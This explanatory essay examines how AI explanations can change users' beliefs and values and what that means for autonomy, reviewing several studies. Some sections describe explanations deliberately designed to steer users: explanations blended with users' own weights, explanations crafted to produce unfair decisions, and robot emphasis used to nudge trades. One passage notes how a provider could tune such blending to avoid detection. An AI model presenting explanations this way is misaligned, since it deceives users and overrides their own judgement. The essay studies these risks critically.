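# How AI explanations can change what people value, and what that means for autonomy

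## What explanations, values and autonomy are

An AI explanation is an account of why an AI system gave a particular output, such as why a bank's model turned down a loan or why a chatbot suggested one course of action over another. Explanations let people check a system's work, catch its mistakes and contest its decisions. They also reach people who are making up their minds, and they present some considerations as the ones that counted. A reader may then give those considerations more weight, in that decision or in later ones. Whether the reader has learned something or been steered by someone else is a question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own values, with the competence to act on them.

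The stakes grow as people ask these systems larger questions. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect that people may consult AI assistants about long-range plans and even which goals to pursue in life, and that the assistants could thereby influence who their users want to become.

### A choice between two kinds of care

For example, a woman might be choosing between staying at home with visiting carers and moving into a residential home. She scores each option from 0 to 10 on two competing considerations, independence and safety. Home care gets 9 for independence and 4 for safety, and residential care gets 3 and 9. All the numbers in this example are invented.

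Her value weights are the shares of importance that she gives to the two considerations, and they add up to 1. If independence has weight *w*, safety has weight 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

- home care: 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 5*w*
- residential care: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

| Weight on independence | Home care | Residential care | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 3.6 | home |
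| 0.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 | home |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | home |
| 5/11 (about 0.45) | 6.3 | 6.3 | tie |
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | residential |

She starts with a weight of 0.6 on independence, so home care wins by 7.0 to 5.4. Her choice flips if that weight falls below 5/11, about 0.45. A drop of roughly 0.15 is therefore enough for her to choose to leave her house, even though the facts about both options are unchanged.

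Few people think in figures like these, and the sum assumes that extra safety can make up for lost independence. Some people would refuse that trade altogether. Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff's *Preferences* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) discusses alternatives whose advantages we cannot compare on a common scale, and no set of weights exists for someone who sees the care decision that way. The arithmetic is still useful for separating things that people conflate in ordinary conversation.

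### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose that a care-planning system recommends residential care and the woman asks why.

She might get a feature-based display, which is a list or chart of the inputs that affected the output and by how much. It could list two falls in the past year (+30), living alone (+15) and wanting to stay at home (−10). Developers can get these numbers from the internal weights of a simple model, or by varying the inputs to a complicated one and recording how the output changes.

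She might instead get a self-explanation, in which the system explains its own output in ordinary language: "I recommended residential care mainly because you have fallen twice and live alone." This gives much the same information as the chart. But a language model generates that sentence the same way it generates any other, so the explanation may not match what drove the recommendation. How closely it matches is called its faithfulness.

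Or she might get a justification, which gives reasons for thinking the recommendation is right, whether or not those reasons produced it: "A broken hip would limit your freedom more than moving would, and at this stage safety should come first." That sentence doesn't describe the system, and the argument would be just as strong or weak if a doctor had written it or if the system had picked residential care at random.

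Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. "Why is she selling her car?" can be a request for either. The parallel with AI is loose, since a care-planning system probably has no motives, but what produced a recommendation can still differ from what supports it. A recommendation that resulted from a data error can come with a sound justification, and a perfectly faithful explanation can reveal that a postcode was the deciding factor.

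A justification also makes open claims about what matters. "Safety should come first" is a claim about how the woman ought to weigh two things, and she can disagree with it. The +30 beside her falls on the chart only records how much the model's output depended on them. If the developers trained the model to predict what care planners had recommended to earlier clients, the long bar means that planners tended to recommend a move for people who had fallen. It gives her no reason to think that her falls deserve three times as much attention as her own wish to stay. But she is using the chart to make a decision, so she could easily take "counted most" to mean "matters most". Her neighbours and her garden have no bar, and she may stop considering them though no one has argued that they are unimportant. Because the chart implies a ranking of considerations without stating it, she has no explicit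 claim to dispute.

AI systems in use often mix these kinds of explanation. For example, "You have fallen twice, so safety has to come first" begins as a self-explanation and ends as a justification, and a reader in a hurry will probably not notice the change.

### Beliefs, judgements, preferences and values

"Falls are common at home" is a belief, and statistics can settle whether it is true. "She should move" is a judgement about one case on one occasion.

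Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff define a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that in economics the comparison covers everything the person thinks relevant. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes his account and denies that economists need such an explicit definition, but Hausman's account fits the care case well. The woman's preference for home care is her overall comparison of the options, which already reflects her beliefs about them and the weight she gives each consideration.

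A value, one of the things that go into the sum, is a fairly stable standard by which the woman judges what matters and how much. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), who developed an influential theory of basic values, holds that people rank their values by importance and that trade-offs among competing values guide what they do. Values also apply across situations. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns a particular action or object. If independence is one of her values, it should affect not only her choice of care but also whether she lets her son manage her money and whether she takes the bus or waits for a lift.

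Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, but become aware of them when the options favor different values, as home care and residential care do. So the woman may well receive an explanation just when she is putting her priorities into words for the first time.

A change in belief alone can reverse a preference. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff describe a model of this by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In the model, each possible world *w* has a fixed utility *u*(*w*), and the utility of an option X is the average of *u* over the worlds in which X is true, weighted by their probability. When a person comes to accept a proposition A, she discards the worlds in which A is false, so her new utility for X is the old utility of "X and A". This can completely reverse her preferences between options without changing *u*, her evaluation of fully described worlds.

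The woman might learn that people who fall at home often stop going out alone, and lower home care's independence score from 9 to 6. Her weights stay the same, so she values independence as much as before, but the totals become 5.2 for home care and 5.4 for residential care, and she moves. A second woman keeps all the original scores, but her weight on independence falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Her totals are 6.0 for home care and 6.6 for residential care, so she moves too. An observer who sees only the decisions cannot tell which woman's values changed.

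With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, bad news about the safety of home care would not be enough to reverse her choice, because even a safety score of zero would only tie the two options at 5.4. If a system tells her only about the danger of falls and she then decides to move, either her weights have shifted or she has drawn another conclusion about her independence.

Some economists have doubted that anything beyond changed information is needed to account for cases like these. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could account for addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. If that were true in every case, an explanation could change what people know but not what they value. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff are sceptical, because models that trace preference change to belief work only under fairly strong restrictions. Jeffrey's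 model has to hold *u* fixed, which assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether an explanation can change *u*.

### Evidence that a value has changed

As the example of the two women shows, a changed answer is not enough to establish that a person's values have changed. Values can also change while the answer stays the same. For example, someone whose weight on independence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a drop of almost half, still picks home care.

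A researcher therefore has to measure the weights. One way is to hold the facts constant, by giving everyone the same scores for both options or by asking people for their own scores separately, so that any remaining change is in the weights. The researcher can then pose the same conflict in a setting the explanation did not cover, such as whether an old friend should stop driving. If safety now counts for more there too, a general standard has probably changed. If it counts for more only in the care question, the woman may have learned only an answer to that question. The researcher also needs to ask again later, without showing the explanation, because a value shift by definition outlasts the judgement in which it first appeared. Stated weights also change on their own, so the study needs a comparison group that receives the same recommendation without an explanation.

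Even with a careful design, the discovery of a value can be mistaken for a change in it. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff distinguish two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Reflection can fill some gaps in only one way, because a complete ordering was already there to find, but it could fill others in several ways. If the woman had never weighed independence against safety before, and she settles on 0.4 after reading an explanation, she may have uncovered a priority she already had, or she may have acquired one that a different explanation would have set at 0.6.

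People can also change how they describe their values, which is easy to confuse with a change in the values themselves. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which 20 participants saw charts comparing their self-reported values with values a language model had inferred for them, along with a written log of the model's reasoning for each score. The two sets of scores matched moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.58 and 63.6% of the model's scores within one point of the participant's own. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the AI had reshaped how participants saw their own values, and 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. A small interview study cannot establish how common this is, but it does give a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, since a woman who reads that she prizes safety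 may rate it higher next time without living any differently.

### Autonomy and its two parts

Accounts of autonomy usually include two groups of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency and authenticity.

Competence means having capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and being free from systematic self-deception. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025) divides competence for a single decision into choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. The woman has to be able to express a decision, know the relevant facts, grasp what the decision means for her, and draw consistent conclusions from her premises. A good explanation can help with most of these.

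Authenticity requires that the desires and values behind the decision be in some sense her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value her own, with some saying it depends on whether she endorses it on reflection and others on how she acquired it. A decision can have one part of autonomy without the other. The woman might finish a session understanding fall risks much better, and reason faultlessly from there, but give safety a weight that she absorbed from a bar chart and never considered.

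The standard for autonomy should not be so high that any outside influence counts as a loss. The encyclopedia's entry separates basic autonomy, a status that most adults have, from an ideal of complete freedom from manipulation and self-distortion that perhaps nobody reaches. By that ideal, the woman's talks with her doctor and her daughter would be suspect too. The entry also allows autonomy to be local, so addicted smokers can be autonomous in general and still lack control over their smoking. Similarly, a system's undue influence on one of the woman's values would leave most of her self-government intact.

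In the care example, independence means doing things for oneself, such as cooking, dressing and going out when one likes. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) treats it as one of four overlapping aspects of autonomy, alongside choice, control and identity. A woman who thinks it through and gives up her kitchen for a safer room governs her life as fully as one who stays where she is. An explanation does not damage her autonomy merely by leading her to care less about independence.

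Epistemic autonomy is the capacity to form and revise one's views by assessing reasons for oneself, including reasons received from others. A person can therefore learn from an AI system or a teacher without giving up any autonomy. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, argues that the opposite of thinking for oneself is mere deference, in which a person accepts a claim solely on someone's word. Others can supply the reasons and even teach us how to evaluate them, as long as we do the evaluating ourselves.

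Deference is sometimes appropriate too. Matheson describes Luna, who asks a chemist friend for the molecular formula of caffeine and who would be more likely to get it wrong if she worked it out herself. The woman is in the same position with fall statistics. But it is hard to say who would be an expert on how much her independence should count. A former resident could tell her what giving up her kitchen is like, and that might rightly change her scores or even her weights, but she would still have to judge how much the testimony mattered to her.

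Matheson borrows a demanding description of the epistemically autonomous person from the philosopher Sandy Goldberg: she has the reasons for her decision, appreciates their significance, and could spell out how they bear on it. A bare recommendation gives the woman only the system's word to go on, while a justification gives her reasons that she may examine or accept uncritically. If someone later asks why she now puts safety first, she could fluently repeat the system's justification without having weighed it, and a listener would have trouble telling whether she had.

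## How feature-based explanations change what people weigh

A chart of inputs could change, in four steps, what a person weighs. It draws her attention to some inputs, and she gives them more weight in the case in front of her. If she sees many such charts, she may revise her general view of what matters in such cases, and then apply that view to questions the system wasn't used for. In the care example, the woman would notice the long bar beside her falls, give falls more weight in her own decision, come to see falling as the main danger of old age, and later press a friend to sell a house with stairs.

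The usual design of these charts makes the first step easy. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), bars pointed right for an income above $50,000 and left for one below it, and participants learned from the instructions that a longer bar meant a stronger influence. Readers can infer more from such a chart than it shows, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) says researchers often overlook this problem.

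People also skip explanations. Harvard D3, a Harvard research institute, describes a loan experiment in which about 80% of participants chose to see an AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. The main experiments on the later steps showed the explanation automatically, so their effects may be larger than in software where people have to open it.

### An investment game

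*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) was an early demonstration of the other three steps. In its first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. In each round, the investor had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a borrower, including patience, competitiveness and agreeableness. She could keep the money, or invest it and get 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing if he didn't. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay.

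Participants judged 10 borrowers without help, then 20 new ones with an AI's predictions, and finally the first 10 again without help. During the middle stage, one group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw coloured bars from LIME, a widely used explanation method. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records what the model predicts for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original case. Each bar shows how much a trait contributes in that formula. Participants did not find out during the game how their decisions had turned out.

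Bauer and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait affected people's decisions to invest. They compared the changes in the two groups to separate the effect of the bars from the effect of the predictions.

| Trait | What the bars showed | Effect on its weight while the bars were visible | Effect after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | strong sign against repayment | +240.0% | +148.6% |
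| Patience | strong sign of repayment | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | almost no influence | −44.7% | no significant change |

Predictions without bars caused no significant lasting change in the weights, so the explanations seem to have caused the lasting changes. But their effect differed by trait. Participants already took competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one, and the bars strengthened both beliefs. Participants had relied most on agreeableness. They relied on it less while the bars showed that it hardly mattered, then went back to their old weighting.

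Participants who had seen the bars also gave little weight to most of the remaining traits. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people may have focused on the few traits that they or the AI considered important.

The explanations made people worse at the game. In the middle stage, participants who saw the bars made the more profitable decision 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. The gap was about the same in the last stage (56.5% against 62.7%). Most of the decline came from decisions about highly competitive borrowers, who had repaid about as often as everyone else. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants who saw the bars overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% in the other group. The AI's prediction already reflected competitiveness, so these participants in effect counted it twice.

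Even a temporary change in how much weight someone gives a consideration can decide a one-off choice. Suppose the woman strongly values independence, but a chart shows only a tiny bar for it. She may give independence less weight while she reads the chart and return to her old view a week later, after she has signed the contract for the residential home.

### Property experts and a different city

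Because laypeople in an abstract game might be unusually easy to influence, Bauer and colleagues ran a second study with 153 property professionals, who had worked in the industry for 13.8 years on average. The experts estimated the asking price per square metre of real apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district.

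The experts first stated how much they thought each attribute raised or lowered the price. Depending on their group, they then priced eight more apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging how much each one changes it when added to different combinations of the others. Afterwards, the experts stated their beliefs again, without help. On average, beliefs moved by €299 in the group that saw explanations and by about €166 in each of the other two.

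To measure how far the explanations pulled each belief, Bauer and colleagues used a simple formula:

new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

Suppose an expert thinks a balcony adds €1,000, then sees explanations that put it at €200. If *a*, the weight on the expert's old belief, is 0.75, the new estimate is €800. Seeing explanations moved about 25 percentage points of the weight in this formula from the experts' old beliefs to the displayed figures.

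The pull was about 50% stronger when the explanation agreed with the expert about whether an attribute raised or lowered the price. The difference came mainly from beliefs experts held confidently, for which the estimated pull was 0.446 when the explanation agreed and 0.145 when it disagreed. For less confident beliefs, agreement made no significant difference.

Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, on the grounds that an ideal reasoner would not weigh an explanation by whether it agreed with her. That standard is a little harsh, because it assumes she knows how reliable the explanations are. Someone with 14 years in the trade might reasonably suspect that the system is faulty when it contradicts something she knows well. But participants in the investment game had no such expertise, and the belief that the bars reinforced most predicted repayment poorly.

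Finally, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market, again without help. In a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave an average price of €3,140, compared with €4,752 for those who had worked unaided throughout. In a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €5,231. The difference between the two kinds of district was about €2,950 among experts who had seen explanations and about €480 among those who had worked unaided. The explanations, which were for apartments in other cities, had shown a difference of only about €1,265.

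These groups were small, and the result for districts with many Green voters was only marginally significant. But the effect came mainly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most, as one would expect if they were applying what they had learned from Frankfurt and Cologne. Their estimates were not measurably more or less accurate than anyone else's.

Written explanations may have a similar influence. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles with help from a language model that explained its labels. They tended to go along with the explanations, and their confidence rose even when the model's label differed from the reference answer.

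### Explanations adjusted to match the user

If people learn most readily from explanations that agree with them, a provider could make the explanations agree. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this on 167 people. Participants first made decisions on their own, and the researchers inferred from these how much weight each person gave to each criterion. In the main phase, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The predictions were always genuine, but the explanations mixed the AI's weights with the participant's own:

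displayed weights = α × user's weights + (1 − α) × AI's weights

When α is 0, the explanation shows the AI's actual criteria, and when α is 1, it shows the participant's own criteria as if they were the AI's. Each participant made 50 decisions, 10 at each of five values of α, without knowing that anyone had adjusted the explanations.

In the care example, the woman gives independence a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4. Suppose the AI gives independence 0.2 and safety 0.8, and recommends residential care. The totals below follow from the displayed weights.

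| α | Displayed weights (independence / safety) | Home care | Residential care | Option the display supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 5.0 | 7.8 | residential |
| 0.25 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 5.5 | 7.2 | residential |
| 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | residential |
| 0.75 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | home |
| 1 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | home |

At α = 0.5, the AI appears to give independence twice as much weight as it actually does, but the displayed weights still support residential care. The woman sees a system that broadly shares her priorities and reached a different answer, so she may conclude that she added things up wrongly. At α = 0.75, the displayed weights no longer support the recommendation, and she could notice the mismatch if she did the sum. The switch happens at about α = 0.64, so a careful provider could set α just below that without creating a mismatch she could find by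 doing the sum.

Some evidence suggests that people like this combination of familiar reasons and an unfamiliar conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people seeking advice preferred an AI adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the option their values did not favour. When the adviser recommended the option their values favoured, sharing their reasons made no significant difference.

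Yang and colleagues used three tasks, which differed in how much was at stake and whether there was a right answer:

- **Income:** participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Agreement with the AI rose significantly once α reached 0.75.
- **Dating:** participants predicted whether someone would want a second date. Agreement again rose at 0.75 and above, and it also rose at 0.25.
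- **Recidivism:** participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose, most notably at 0.75 and above.

Agreement is a crude measure of influence, since people often would have reached the AI's answer on their own. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) develops alternative measures and applies them to about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. Yang and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing each setting with the unadjusted display, which excludes agreement people would have reached with the genuine explanation.

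The recidivism result is only mildly reassuring. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which used the same three tasks, notes that the high-stakes framing of recidivism is a recognised reason people rely too little on AI advice. Participants may have held back out of general caution, without noticing anything wrong with the explanations. The explanations also increased their trust in the system despite misdescribing it, and that trust could affect their later decisions.

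People differed less in their susceptibility as the explanations came closer to their own criteria, becoming "more uniformly susceptible", as Yang and colleagues put it. We would normally hope that some users are sceptical enough to notice problems for the rest, but explanations tailored to each person may weaken that safeguard.

After the experiment, the researchers revealed the adjustment and asked participants for their views. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% objected to it, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said it should be mandatory. Participants were more accepting in the dating task, but still expected to be told. They had just learned that someone had misled them, which may have made their answers more critical. Even so, a provider could not conclude that people who tolerate adjusted explanations also accept not being told about the adjustment.

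### Explanations chosen by predicting the reader

Matching the user's criteria is a fairly crude method, because it assumes that familiar reasons persuade. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) instead used data on how 272 people responded to AI recommendations and explanations. They trained a model to predict the decision a person would make after seeing a given explanation, then searched for explanations that would make a chosen decision more likely. Each explanation had to support the AI's recommendation overall, which rules out the kind of mismatch that the woman could have caught at α = 0.75.

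Nearly 1,200 more people were tested on predicting income, predicting recidivism, and detecting biased or toxic text. Some saw ordinary LIME or SHAP explanations, and others saw ones that Li and Yin had designed to make decisions unfair, for example by encouraging people to predict high incomes for men and low incomes for women. Within each task, everyone received predictions from the same AI. The designed explanations significantly widened the gap in error rates between groups in the income, recidivism and bias tasks, but their effect in the toxicity task was marginal.

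Li and Yin also tried to use the method to improve decisions. They aimed to steer people toward the answer that a statistical combination of human judgement and AI prediction would give, since such combinations tend to be more accurate than either alone. Accuracy improved significantly in the same three tasks, but not in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

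Participants in both cases rated the designed explanations no differently from the ordinary ones on transparency, usefulness, trust and several other measures. But Li and Yin had no access to the AI's workings and started each search from random numbers, so the designed explanations supported the AI's recommendation without having any particular connection to how the AI reached it. A provider that surveyed its users would therefore learn little about whether its explanations were accurate.

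Steering also worked in this study on recidivism, the task in which Yang and colleagues found no change in decisions. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people will resist steering just because the subject is serious.

### Steering people for their own good

Given this improvement in accuracy, perhaps providers should choose explanations for their effect on users' decisions. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) defends a version of this idea called Nudge-XAI. The system predicts how a user will react if it shows or emphasises a particular explanation, and picks the presentation most likely to bring her decision close to the AI's suggestion. The idea comes from libertarian paternalism, the view that it is acceptable to guide people towards better choices as long as they remain free to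 choose otherwise.

Part of the case for Nudge-XAI is hard to dispute. Showing people every available explanation can overwhelm them, so someone has to choose which ones to show. Nudge-XAI, unlike the methods of Yang's and Li's teams, doesn't have to falsify the figures. The user also makes the final decision, so she can still reject the AI's advice when it is wrong.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested the idea with a stock-trading simulation that lasted 45 virtual days. A robot read out explanations and stressed some of them by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes. Looking back at the data, the authors sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they had traded:

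- 16 followed the AI's suggestions closely and earned the most.
- 10 traded cautiously and came second.
- 14 followed the suggestions too slowly and did worse.
- 11 tended at first to do the opposite of what the AI suggested, and did worst.

The paper concludes from this variety that the system left people free to choose and even enhanced their autonomy. The variety shows that the robot forced nobody. But autonomy, on the account used here, also depends on how people reach their decisions, and a trader who buys because the robot waved its arm at the right moment may not have assessed any reasons. The analysis also has no comparison group that heard the explanations without emphasis, so it can't show how much the emphasis helped.

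Their proposed remedy makes the problem worse. They suggest strengthening the nudge for people who respond slowly and weakening it for those who rebel, so that more users benefit. They cite the variety in people's responses as evidence of freedom, but if the remedy worked perfectly, everyone would do what the AI suggested and that variety would disappear.

Unlike the woman's decision about care, trading also has an agreed measure of success. To nudge her towards the better option, a provider would first have to decide how much her independence is worth. She may underestimate the danger of falls, and emphasising the statistics could then help her. But if the system emphasises whatever will get her to accept a weight of 0.2 on independence, the provider has decided for her how much her independence is worth.

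### Why the provider has room to choose

A rule against false explanations would not remove this power, because one output can have several accurate explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, calls this the disagreement problem. Bauer and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, for example, can give somewhat different figures for the same case.

For example, an invented system adds 30 points towards residential care if a client has fallen and lives alone, and 20 points if she is over 85. A client who meets all three conditions scores 50. One way to explain the score is to remove each input in turn and record the drop. Another is to use Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. These average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could enter the calculation. A fall adds nothing if it enters before "lives alone" and 30 points if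 it enters afterwards, so its Shapley value is 15.

| Input | Drop in score when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Has fallen | 30 | 15 |
| Lives alone | 30 | 15 |
| Over 85 | 20 | 20 |

The client's age matters least by the first method and most by the second, though neither column contains an error. The drops show what would happen if one fact were different, while the Shapley values divide the 50 points among the facts. A provider could use the drops either to get clients to think about falls, which they can do something about, or to frighten them.

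Providers can also shape an explanation through their choice of model. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs. *EXAGREE* (2024) proposes searching these models for the one whose explanations best agree with a stakeholder's own ranking of the inputs, and treats disagreement among explanations as a way to meet different people's needs. This is more honest than Yang's mixture because the explanation can show the weights the system actually uses. But if the chosen model still recommends residential care, the woman receives reasons that match her priorities, and she may not know that equally accurate models would have produced different ones.

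### Whether a changed weighting is a changed value

Neither of these experiments is direct evidence that explanations change values, because the participants mostly predicted facts. The investors wanted money before and after they saw the bars, but they changed their beliefs about which borrowers would repay. The property experts changed their beliefs about prices. In the care example, these would be changes in the scores rather than in the weights.

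The dating task comes closer to measuring values, since people drew on their own tastes to make the prediction. But Yang and colleagues measured agreement with the AI while the explanation was on the screen, and their method could work without changing anyone's values. The woman who accepts residential care at α = 0.5 may still give independence a weight of 0.6. If so, she has formed a false belief about what the AI weighed and made a choice that her own weights don't support, which is a problem for her autonomy even though her values haven't changed.

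Still, an explanation of what predicts an outcome may in practice change what people value, because it is easy to read a feature's long bar as a sign that the feature should be a priority. Bauer and colleagues imagine recruiters who already believe that women are less productive and who see an explanation that counts being female against an applicant. The explanation would reinforce a belief about productivity, but the recruiters would act on that belief when deciding how to treat people, and might apply it to other jobs as well.

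It is unclear whether explanations would change values more or less than beliefs. An AI trained on thousands of sales plausibly has information about prices that an expert lacks, but the woman has much less reason to defer to it about how much her independence should count. If she recognises the difference, the effect on her weights should be smaller. But an investor who overrates competitiveness can eventually discover the mistake from her losses, while the woman will get no comparable evidence that she has given safety too much weight.

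## Whether the reasons matter, or only the advice

When a system recommends residential care and explains why, the woman receives both advice and reasons, and either could change her mind. If the advice alone would have had the same effect, she deferred to the system and its reasons made no difference to her choice. Or the reasons may have changed how she weighs safety against independence, and she could weigh them the same way in other decisions. Two experiments have tried to separate these possibilities for moral judgements, and they reached opposite conclusions.

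### One dilemma, with and without an argument

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge and into the path of a runaway trolley. Pushing him would kill him but save five people.

Before answering, participants read a short exchange in which someone asked for advice on sacrificing one person to save five. The advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, which sometimes produced arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers took one answer of each kind and made a second version of each by deleting the argument and leaving only the sentence of advice. Some participants read that the adviser was ChatGPT, and others that it was a "moral advisor". The experiment ran in May 2023, and the analysis covers the 1,269 people who could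 afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

| Adviser | Argument included | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | no | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The gap between people who received opposite advice is a simple measure of how much the advice influenced them. It was very large in every row, and slightly smaller when the advice came with an argument. Krügel and colleagues tested each pair of percentages and found no significant difference between advice with and without an argument. For ChatGPT, the p-values were 0.19 for advice to push and 0.49 for advice against, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

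A non-significant result doesn't rule out a real effect. Judging from the published percentages and group sizes, the 11-point difference between ChatGPT's two gaps has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points, so ChatGPT's arguments might have narrowed the gap by as much as 25 points or widened it by about 3. The experiment can't establish that arguments weaken advice, but it makes it unlikely that these arguments strengthened it much. The figures for the moral adviser are less conclusive and are compatible with a widening of up to about 11 points.

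Every group received advice, so the gap combines the effects of both recommendations. Most people reject pushing the stranger when nobody advises them, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect. The gaps may also be somewhat inflated because the analysis left out people who misremembered the advice, who had probably paid less attention to it.

Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without one. But they didn't follow it more often.

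Krügel and colleagues explain this as rationalisation. A moral dilemma is unpleasant, and any advice offers a way out of it, so people follow the advice and then look for a respectable reason for having done so. As evidence, the researchers note that participants who followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than those who followed the human adviser gave that adviser (2.79 against 3.19, when there was an argument), yet rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). On this account, they couldn't justify their choice by ChatGPT's moral authority, so they persuaded themselves that the advice made sense.

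This is possible, but the ratings fit other explanations too. People may have expected little from a chatbot in 2023 and been impressed by any sensible answer. The comparison also covers only people who chose to follow the advice, and those who followed ChatGPT's advice may have differed from those who followed the moral adviser's.

If the rationalisation account is right, a justification could still affect the woman's values, but only after she has decided. She might accept residential care because she is tired of the question, repeat the system's justification to her daughter a few times, and eventually believe it and act on it in other decisions. Krügel and colleagues measured one judgement about one dilemma, so their result is not evidence for or against this.

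### Eighteen dilemmas and a synthetic voice

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons made a large difference. They adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a participant hears a unanimous group give a scripted answer before giving her own. Their 165 participants considered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered alone, and the other participants fell into three groups:

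- One group joined a video call with six other people, who were all working for the researchers.
- Another group heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI system, give a brief answer to each dilemma.
- The last group heard the same kind of voice add one or two sentences of justification, for example that an option would save more lives.

The voice came from recordings played by a member of the research team, not from an AI system. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the people on the call and the voice all gave answers that the researchers had picked because they went against common moral opinion.

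Venerina and colleagues report that participants conformed more to the voice that gave reasons than to the voice that gave only answers, a large difference of 0.80 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 79% of the people who heard reasons would have conformed more than the average person who heard only answers. Conformity also did not differ significantly between the people who heard reasons and those on the video call, but with roughly 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

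Participants answered aloud and also filled in an individual form. Spoken and written answers differed 56.15% of the time in the video-call group and 2.6% of the time among those who heard the AI voice give reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people agreed with the human majority only in public, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds.

The inference goes too far, because the difference was even smaller, at 0.8%, among people who heard only bare answers and who, by the researchers' own account, were hardly influenced. Matching answers therefore don't show that anyone was persuaded, and may show only that people felt no need to pretend in front of a machine. A form filled in during the same session also can't show whether a change of mind would last, and testing that takes experiments that run for weeks.

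### Problems with the conformity measure

The paper also describes its main measure inconsistently. Venerina and colleagues calculated the average distance between each participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. The paper states that the predicted answers came from the control group, whose answers the script was meant to contradict. By that description, a participant with a small distance had resisted the script. The measure would make sense if the predicted answers were the scripted ones.

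These two readings give opposite results. The average distance was 1.56 for bare answers, 1.23 for answers with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. If these are distances from the control group's answers, reasons made people conform less, and the study no longer conflicts with the trolley experiment.

The interviews support the researchers' reading. Several people who had heard bare answers dismissed the AI as soulless or not yet fully trained, while some who had heard reasons described it as a guide. But the interviews covered only about 20 people from each group, and the researchers offer them as illustrations. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the measure uses spoken or written answers. If it uses written ones, it would be surprising for the video-call group to score as the strongest conformers, because they so often abandoned the majority in writing.

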